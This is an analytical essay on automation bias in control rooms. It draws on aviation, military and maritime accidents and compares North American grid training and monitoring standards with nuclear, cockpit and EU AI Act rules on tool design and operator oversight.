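The throttle case closely resembles a crash in 1972, when a crew busy with a faulty landing gear light didn't notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. Designers corrected this fault in most autopilots, which now sound or flash an alert when they disconnect. But two decades after the 1972 crash, the throttle on this aircraft still disconnected without an alert that would catch a pilot's attention, and the aircraft slowed by almost 40 knots and stalled.

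Sheridan and Nadler give each case a short heading that names what went wrong. Only two headings mention training, while eight mention design or a designer. This tally probably understates the importance of training. For example, the heading for the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* mentions over-reliance on automation and a lack of awareness that the automation had failed. But in Sheridan and Nadler's account, investigators also blamed the company for not making sure that the crew understood the automation.

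The *Royal Majesty* is also the closest parallel to the Ohio control room. A cable to its satellite antenna frayed, and the navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from its course and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and tide, but the map display still looked normal. The officers relied on the display instead of lookouts and navigation aids, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket. A line of text indicated the change, but it was too inconspicuous to draw the crew's attention. Better training might have led the officers to check their position another way, and a prominent warning would have given them a reason to do so.

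Training and interface design both still have advocates. At a roundtable held by the Volpe Center, Sumwalt reviewed lessons about automation from transport accidents and argued that designers should "make sure the operator is paying attention". Another speaker, Serfaty, warned that over-reliance on automation could have unintended consequences if operators lacked appropriate training. Many of the accidents involved faults in both training and design, so the accident record doesn't establish which remedy is better.

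In some accidents, people relied on automation too little. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Training that only taught crews to doubt automation would not have prevented this.

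### Patriot and AEGIS

The accidents so far involve training that was missing or too weak. Training can also cause over-reliance, as Kahn and colleagues argue in comparing two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and guide missiles to shoot them down. Each has a mode in which the software identifies threats and a person approves the launch, and another in which the software launches unless a person stops it.

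Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the units misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, a person had approved the launch. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic launching the default, and critics said the training stressed rote drills over judgment. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators had become used to "trusting the system without question".

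The Navy gave people a larger part in identifying targets. Several qualified sailors are involved, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

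The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine and training affect how much people rely on automation, since the two systems worked in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence of how large that effect is. The incidents took place 15 years apart, and Patriot crews also had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision. A 2005 Defense Science Board review found fault with Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy, so the Army's training was not the only problem. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it can't show what that crew had learned. It also instructed sailors to assume that an unidentified contact was an enemy if time was short, which could make a mistaken launch more likely.

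The Patriot case is a warning to utilities about what their training rewards. Suppose trainers time operators on how quickly they carry out a tool's redispatch recommendations, and every recommendation in the exercises is right. The operators will become faster but will probably check the recommendations less. The training would then have made automation bias worse, even though the utility's records would show that its operators were fully trained.

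### What case reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, so they know which clues mattered. On the afternoon of the blackout, those clues were mixed with misleading ones. The tree crew named the wrong line. AEP had a confirmed record of the first disturbance, but a minute after its second call it dismissed part of that record as a "fluke". MISO missed alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, while its contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00. The six or seven calls that mattered are easy to pick out in the task force's timeline, but the operators had to recognize them while handling everything else.

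Hindsight also leaves investigators free to choose among several causes. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali in Colombia after its pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Sheridan and Nadler repeat seven explanations of this one mistake:

- The captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot.
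- The pilot didn't verify how the entry would change the course.
- The chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon.
- The computer didn't warn that it had selected a more distant beacon.
- The airline hadn't trained its crews on duplicate codes.
- The supplier of the charts and navigation data hadn't told airlines about the differences between them.
- No worldwide standard for navigation data existed.

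All seven can be true at once, but each leads to a different recommendation. The airline could order a training course within weeks. The manufacturer would need much longer to redesign the computer, and a worldwide standard would need the agreement of many countries. An investigator who wants change soon therefore has a reason to emphasise training, even if another remedy would prevent more accidents.

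It is hard to say how often investigators give in to this temptation. The task force defined causes partly by asking which organisations had a duty to anticipate the problem. This is sensible for a body that has to make recommendations, but it favours causes that a particular organisation can be told to address. But the task force criticised tools and software as well as training, and the investigators of the throttle accident pointed to the better warnings on other aircraft. Establishing a general habit would require comparing the causes found with the remedies recommended across many investigations.

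Case reports also can't show how well a remedy works, because they leave out the errors that people caught. Suppose 90 of 100 control rooms train their operators to handle tool failures, and over some years 6 of the trained rooms and 4 of the 10 untrained rooms have an accident. The accident rate would be 6.7% in the trained rooms and 40% in the others. But investigators would find trained operators in 60% of the accidents and might conclude that training doesn't help. A good display could look useless for the same reason.

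FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before without causing a blackout, so on those occasions operators either noticed in time or were lucky. A record of what they did might have been as useful as the investigation of the later blackout. Aviation collects some such records through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which MITRE describes as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Pilots and controllers can use it to report mistakes that did no harm. Their reports can reveal a confusing display before it causes an accident, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unnoticed or unreported.

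## What regulators and utilities require of training and of tool design

The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended both better training and better tools, but only regulators could make either compulsory. Regulators acted on both, at very different speeds. We can use their record to test a common complaint about control rooms, that institutions train operators to make up for tools whose workings the operators cannot see.

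### What would show that training is a substitute

Rules would support the complaint if they required training, set few or no requirements for tool design, and used training as the remedy for a design fault that the rule-makers knew about.

The last condition matters most, because a regulator that had never thought about opaque tools would also have a training rule and no design rule, but out of neglect. A regulator that relies on training needs to be persuaded that training is too weak for the job, while one that has overlooked the problem may only need to be told about it.

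If a regulator is using training as a substitute for tools whose advice operators can inspect, its training rule should also mention bad advice, failed alarms or over-reliance.

Written rules alone don't determine how utilities behave. If a utility buys an opaque tool and schedules a course because the rules require only a course, it has substituted training for better tool design, even if no regulator intended that.

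### The training standard

NERC drafts reliability standards, the industry votes on them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to approve them for the United States. The training standard, PER-005-2, is NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, most of which has also been mandatory in British Columbia since October 2016. It makes a systematic approach to training compulsory for transmission operators, reliability coordinators and balancing authorities (the organisations that match generation to demand). Each organisation must do the following:

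1. List the real-time tasks that affect reliability, using a documented method, and review the list every calendar year.
2. Design training from the list and deliver it.
3. Verify at least once that each operator can perform each task assigned to them.
4. Verify this again within six months for any task that it adds or changes.
5. Evaluate the programme every calendar year and make the changes it needs.

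Organisations responsible for the limits most dangerous to breach must also use a simulator or similar technology for emergency training. Training requirements also cover support staff, some generation dispatchers and some owners of transmission lines.

This meets the first condition, because none of the six requirements concerns tool design. But none of them mentions automation, failed alarms or over-reliance either, which is odd if their purpose is to make up for bad tools.

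If a utility gives its operators a tool that recommends redispatch, the effect of the standard depends on the task list. If the list includes "relieve an overloaded line", the utility could argue that only the software has changed, not the task. If it decides that the task has changed, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. In that time, the tool in the invented control room would give about 10 wrong recommendations, or two to each of the five crews.

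The requirements also do not specify what the verification should contain. NERC accepts a supervisor's check sheet or a test result as evidence. In its guidance, it suggests judging a task by measures such as speed, accuracy and quality, and gives the example of returning the system's loading to normal limits. An operator who accepts correct advice without checking it will do well on these measures.

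If 2% of the tool's recommendations are wrong and the supervisor watches an operator handle ten ordinary ones, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. An operator who never checks the recommendations would therefore usually pass.

In a more useful test, which needn't be much longer, the supervisor could plant five wrong recommendations and pass anyone who rejects at least four. An operator who catches 27% of errors, the rate in the invented control room, would pass about 2% of the time, while one who catches 90% would pass about 92% of the time. Operators probably check more when they know they are being tested, so a pass would show that they can find errors, but not that they will look for them on a quiet night shift. PER-005-2 allows a utility to test this way but doesn't require it.

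One verification per task also can't show whether operators check less over time. The yearly evaluation might, but NERC lets organisations support it with evidence such as trainee feedback and course evaluations. FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010) says that in 2007 FERC told NERC to determine whether it could develop meaningful measures of a training programme's effectiveness. PER-005-2 requires no such measure.

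They also set no minimum number of hours. According to FERC, the previous version required at least 32 hours of emergency training for every operator every twelve months. A regulator relying on training to offset increasingly complicated software would be unlikely to drop that minimum, although utilities may still provide as much training as before.

### What the monitoring standards require of tools

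Two other standards, both from NERC, do regulate tools. TOP-010-1, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, covers transmission operators and balancing authorities. IRO-018-1(i), *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, imposes matching duties on reliability coordinators. The "(i)", which was later added to TOP-010-1 too, marks a change in how serious a violation is, but the duties did not change.

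| Duty | Examples from NERC's guidance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Show operators the quality of live data | Flags on readings that are stale, out of range, entered by hand or otherwise suspect | A flag on a meter need not appear beside advice based on that meter |
| Show the quality of the analysis used to assess the grid | Whether a calculation reached a solution and matches live readings | The quality of recommendations made after the assessment |
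| Notify operators when the alarm processor fails | A "heartbeat" or "watchdog" monitor | Problems that a working alarm system doesn't report |

The last duty, monitoring the alarm processor, addresses the fault that left FirstEnergy's operators without alarms. NERC adds that the monitor must keep working when the alarm processor stalls. An early draft specified an "independent" monitor, but the drafters removed that word for clarity. The monitor can be part of the same system as the alarms, provided that one failure doesn't disable both.

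These are real design duties, so the second condition for substitution, weak or absent design duties, holds only in part.

For decision-support tools that recommend actions, the nearest thing to a required confidence display is the duty to show the quality of analysis, which fits machine learning poorly. An ordinary power-flow calculation starts with a guess at the voltages, calculates how much power each substation would then send or receive, and compares the result with the known values. It adjusts the guess until the largest mismatch is below a set tolerance. If the mismatch never gets that small, the software can report that it has no solution. A neural network makes a single pass through its layers and produces an output for almost any input, even a nonsensical one, so the utility would have to invent another sign of poor quality.

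It would also have to decide whether the duty applies. NERC gives contingency analysis as an example of what the duty covers, so a machine-learning model that took over this job would presumably be covered too. A tool that uses the finished results to recommend a redispatch might not be, since the assessment is over by then.

Even a utility that meets these duties in full may not warn operators about stale data where they make decisions. Suppose a redispatch recommendation uses 3,000 readings, and the meter on the overloaded line stopped updating ten minutes ago. The operator's network diagram marks that reading in a different colour, which could satisfy the duty. But the recommendation appears on another screen without a mark, so an operator who looks only at the recommendation is not warned that it relies on a stale reading.

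### Two lines from one blackout

The dates are the best evidence for the complaint. They come from FERC's 2010 proposal, the standards themselves and NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2016), which traces the history of the monitoring standards.

| Year | Training | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The blackout task force recommends better training | It also recommends better real-time tools, and NERC forms a group to study them |
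| 2007 | Training becomes mandatory, with five days of emergency exercises a year | FERC tells NERC to require minimum capabilities for operators' tools |
| 2008 | – | The study group recommends mandatory tools and a standard for the availability of alarms |
| 2009 | NERC proposes a standard based on the systematic approach | NERC starts a project on monitoring tools |
| 2011 | – | NERC pauses the project |
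| 2015 | – | NERC resumes it |
| 2016 | PER-005-2 takes effect in British Columbia | FERC approves the two monitoring standards |
| 2018 | – | The monitoring standards take effect in the United States |

Training became a legal requirement less than four years after the blackout. The duty to tell operators that their alarms have failed began in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout, under NERC's schedule of 18 months from approval. In British Columbia, that duty began in October 2020.

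The alarm requirement took longer partly because NERC had to write it from scratch, whereas it already had a training standard that it could make mandatory in 2007. NERC says it also paused the tools project in early 2011 to put other projects first, including revisions of the main operating standards. Those revisions dealt with monitoring too, so the pause did not mean that NERC had stopped working on the subject.

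In September 2011, the loss of a single line set off a blackout that affected 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico. Investigators again found that operators knew too little about the state of the network. They recommended that organisations make sure their real-time tools are adequate, work properly and run often enough.

The requirement to notify others of lost monitoring also came before the requirement to notify one's own operators. In 2015 FERC approved a standard under which a transmission operator must tell its reliability coordinator about unplanned losses of monitoring that last 30 minutes or more. But without an alarm monitor, the organisation might not notice a loss and so couldn't report it. Unnoticed loss of monitoring was the case that caused most trouble in 2003.

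The slower progress on tools shows that training was easier to regulate, but not that regulators chose it to compensate for the alarm fault. The task force came close to this when it recommended, as FERC recounts, that grid operators, IT staff and their supervisors be trained to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". This training was a response to a known fault in a tool, but the task force also recommended better tools.

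The request then largely disappeared from the training requirements. In 2007, FERC told NERC to consider mandatory training for the staff who support control room software. PER-005-2 does require training for "Operations Support Personnel", but NERC's glossary limits this term to people who assess or coordinate outages or set operating limits, which excludes the people who restart the alarm server. A utility can add "recognise a failed alarm system" to its task list, and it would be sensible to do so, but the requirements don't mention it.

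So the binding rules require design measures for alarm failure but do not explicitly require training for it, which is the reverse of what the complaint predicts.

FERC also took bad data more seriously than NERC did. NERC rates each requirement by the harm a violation could cause, and it proposed "medium" for the duties on data quality, arguing that violations were unlikely to lead to instability or cascading failures. FERC disagreed and raised the rating to "high" in its *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016). It reasoned that utilities' duties to monitor the grid were already rated high, and that the accuracy of the data behind this monitoring should not be rated any lower.

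The alarm monitor and the quality of analysis both kept their medium ratings. PER-005-2 rates the verification of operators' abilities high, but the training programme as a whole medium. These ratings show no consistent preference for training over design.

A training requirement is not obviously cheaper than a design requirement, either. FERC estimated that the paperwork for TOP-010-1 would take a transmission operator 70 hours in the first year and 40 hours in each later year. A control room with 20 operators would have spent 640 hours a year meeting the old minimum for emergency training. This comparison understates the cost of the design requirement because FERC's estimate leaves out the software. Even so, an alarm monitor is fairly simple to build, and cost alone seems a poor explanation for a delay of 14 years.

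### The case for leaving tools to utilities

A defender of the grid's regulators could accept all these gaps but argue that regulators should set outcomes and leave the choice of tools to the people who use them. FERC took roughly this position in 2007. It first told NERC to require a minimum set of tools for reliability coordinators, then explained that it meant "capabilities, not actual tools or products", because a product can become obsolete.

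NERC's study group wanted to go further. In 2008 it recommended making five kinds of tool mandatory:

- alarm tools
- systems that collect live readings
- software that works out from the switch positions how the network is connected
- a state estimator, which calculates the most likely state of the network from imperfect readings
- contingency analysis

The team that drafted the monitoring standards declined. According to NERC, it decided that other standards already required organisations to assess the grid, and that each organisation should be free to choose the tools it needed.

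There are good reasons for this. A small utility with a few substations doesn't need the same software as a regional operator. If NERC had prescribed a particular display in 2008, utilities might now have to keep it beside better ones. And a standard that took seven years to write, including the pause, could hardly keep up with products that change every few months.

The reply works best for visible failures. If an organisation skips a required assessment, its records will show this. Over-reliance on a tool is harder to see, because the outcomes look good as long as the tool is right.

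Suppose that in the invented control room, one in 50 uncaught errors leads to a breach serious enough to be reported to the regulator. Operators who check 30% of recommendations let 14.6 errors a year through, which leads to about one reportable breach every three and a half years. Operators who check nothing let all 20 through, which leads to one every two and a half years. Over a decade the regulator would expect about three reports from the first crew and four from the second, too small a difference to show which crew had stopped checking.

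Requiring a capability would solve this problem without prescribing a product. NERC could, for example, require utilities to show in a simulator that their operators reject most planted errors while still accepting most correct advice. A utility could meet the requirement with better training, a confidence display or a separate power-flow calculation. A utility that failed the test would have to change its training or tools. Such a rule would be consistent with FERC's distinction between capabilities and tools, and it would produce the evidence on grid operators that researchers lack.

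The alarm monitor requirement shows that grid regulators can write a rule of this kind. The standard specifies what the monitor must do and lets the utility choose between a separate system and an application inside the existing one. A similar rule could require any tool that recommends an action to warn operators when the data behind its recommendation are stale.

### What NERC advises about AI

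NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations addresses opaque tools by calling for confidence intervals, explanations of outputs and warnings when a model's inputs fall outside the range of its training data. These are all design measures, but the four recommendations with their own headings in the human factors chapter concern human performance and training.

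A utility manager who skims the headings will therefore see a list of recommendations about people. This is the best evidence on the grid side that an institution aware of opacity turns to training, but it falls short of proof. Recommendations about people are natural in a chapter on human factors, and the text does include design measures. The paper is also only advice, so a utility can ignore all of it without breaking a rule.

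The emphasis still matters, because equal advice on training and design could lead utilities to do more training. A utility that decides to train its operators on AI can add this to a programme that PER-005-2 already requires it to run, evaluate and document. A utility that decides to ask its vendor for confidence intervals has no such framework. It has to write the specification itself, pay for the work and find out whether the intervals are accurate, which they may not be after a distribution shift.

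An out-of-range warning that checks each input separately, which is the obvious design, can miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Suppose a model's training data cover demand from 30 to 70 gigawatts and battery charging from 0 to 5 gigawatts, but charging never exceeded 1 gigawatt while demand was above 60. On a day with 65 gigawatts of demand and 4 gigawatts of charging, both inputs are within range, but the combination is unlike anything in the data. A useful warning has to check combinations, and a utility that orders only "out-of-range warnings" may not get one that does.

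Training would need to address the risk that an operator who sees no warning might assume the model is handling a familiar situation. Over half of the respondents to NERC's 2024 survey already believed they would recognise a bad answer from an AI tool, and the absence of a warning could increase that confidence.

The grid's written rules look more like neglect of decision-support tools than a decision to compensate for their weaknesses with training. The binding design requirements cover only data, analysis and alarms. The binding training requirement doesn't mention opaque tools, and the document that does mention them is not binding.

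### Industries that regulate the interface

Other regulators have gone further in regulating what operators see. In US nuclear power, regulations adopted after the Three Mile Island accident require applicants to submit a control room design that reflects current human factors principles. Staff review the design using NUREG-0700, which contains detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls, and NUREG-0711, which covers how the applicant designed and tested them. Both documents are guidance, so an applicant can propose another way of meeting the regulations.

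PER-005-2 requires a grid organisation to list its operators' tasks and build training from the list. In the nuclear process under NUREG-0711, task analysis also informs staffing, procedures and displays. If operators need to compare a recommendation with a live reading, for instance, the analysis can lead to a screen that shows both, as well as a lesson on comparing them. A utility could build on its existing task list in the same way.

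The nuclear reviewers also expect the applicant to test the finished design with crews in a simulator. If the crews can't manage a scenario, the applicant may have to change the display, the procedure or the training, depending on which caused the problem.

Cockpit rules divide the responsibility differently. Under 14 CFR 25.1302, the manufacturer of a large airliner must show that qualified pilots trained on its equipment can use it to do their tasks safely. The rule assumes that pilots are trained, but it also requires the equipment to present information clearly, behave predictably and unambiguously, and allow pilots to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. An automatic throttle that disconnects almost unnoticed would be hard to defend under this rule, even if training explained it well.

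A tool built on a neural network might also struggle to meet these requirements, because an operator may be unable to predict when a small change in demand will lead to a completely different redispatch. The developer could make it more predictable by limiting it to a short list of approved plans, much as TenneT does. This could reduce performance somewhat, since the best plan for a given day might not be on the list. The cockpit rule requires a manufacturer to face that choice before the equipment enters service, whereas no grid standard obliges a utility to consider it.

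The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating automation bias itself. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that are safety components in the supply of electricity. Under Article 9(5), providers of high-risk systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. This order is much the same as in the hierarchies used for machinery and workplace hazards.

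Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

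The wording on automation bias only requires a system that enables people to stay aware of the bias. The students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong directions just after hearing about it. A provider that displays a permanent reminder about over-reliance might claim to have met this part of the article while changing very little. The order of remedies in Article 9(5) should make that harder, if regulators enforce it.

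The Act requires more than awareness in one case. When a remote biometric identification system produces a match, Article 14 generally forbids the user to act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act does not require such an independent check for a recommendation to disconnect part of a city, where the 15-minute limit would make one difficult.

These articles won't affect grid operators for some time, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for electricity to December 2027. It is also uncertain which control room tools those duties will cover. A system that triggers load shedding to protect equipment looks like a safety component, but a demand forecast used mainly to schedule generators may not be one. The provider of a tool that recommends redispatch could argue either way.

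| Regime | Does it regulate how the tool presents itself? | Does it require training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid | Data quality, analysis quality and alarm failure only | Yes, in detail | Binding |
| US nuclear plants | Yes, including tests with crews | Yes | Binding regulations, with guidance on how to meet them |
| US airliner cockpits | Yes, including predictable behaviour | Yes | Binding |
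| EU high-risk AI | Yes, with design first | Yes, for the people who oversee the system | Deferred to December 2027 |

The comparison shows that a regulator can impose design duties alongside strong training duties, but not how many errors the design duties prevent. A reactor design goes through a long review before anyone builds it, and airliners of one type share nearly the same cockpit. Utilities, however, change their software far more often and configure it for their own networks. A full nuclear-style review of every update could delay a helpful correction for months.

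A grid regulator could adopt the test with crews and require it only for major changes. A new tool that recommends load shedding would need the test, but a new colour scheme for the weather map would not. A retrained model would be harder to classify, because its screen looks the same as before but its errors may have moved to cases that operators have learned not to check.

### What utilities do in practice

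Some utilities probably do more than the rules require, but there is little public evidence either way. Compliance records show that a utility delivered its training, but not whether the training included a wrong recommendation from the tool. Vendor contracts, which would show what a utility asked for in the tool's design, are usually confidential.

ERCOT has published more than most, and its plans don't fit the complaint because they address opacity through design, using explainable AI. The techniques it lists include SHAP, which gives each input a value for its contribution to a prediction, and counterfactual explanations, which show how different inputs would have changed the output.

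The experiments suggest that the choice among these techniques matters. SHAP values resemble the bar charts that did not change reliance in Zhang and colleagues' small experiment. A counterfactual such as "no redispatch needed if line 4 were below 98%" might be more useful, because it shows what reading would overturn the advice. Operators would still need to test whether such counterfactuals help under time pressure.

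ERCOT wants explanations because it worries that power system experts will hesitate to trust machine-learning recommendations they don't understand, which is a concern about under-reliance. A utility that adds explanations to win operators' trust may judge the explanations a success when operators accept more advice, even if some of the extra advice is wrong.

ERCOT's review discusses lack of training mainly as a barrier to building tools. ERCOT has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning software. Courses for these staff could improve the tools but wouldn't teach operators on shift when to doubt them. A utility that reports spending more on "AI training" may mean training in how to develop the tools or in when to doubt them.

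ERCOT's existing method of finding anomalies in its real-time market prices, based on fixed rules, could leave some undetected for over six months. Most of the anomalies came from wrong input data. ERCOT is building a tool that combines statistical tests with machine learning to find them faster. Market prices aren't control room advice, but ERCOT is responding to unnoticed errors with an automatic check instead of telling its staff to be more careful.

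In 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It recommends educating staff about the risks of AI, and also testing models and building in human oversight and ways to fail safely. EPRI's risk assessment programme, SAFERai.power, is voluntary too, since EPRI is a research institute with no power to regulate. Either could influence what utilities ask of their vendors.

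An audit can reveal more about actual practice than a standard or a guide, because auditors can ask for documents that utilities don't publish. In New York's audit of how utilities use AI, it would be especially useful to compare the specification that a utility gave a tool's vendor with the course that it gave the tool's operators. If the utility taught operators to watch for doubtful recommendations but never asked the vendor, in the specification, to make the tool flag them, it is using training to make up for a shortcoming in the tool's design.
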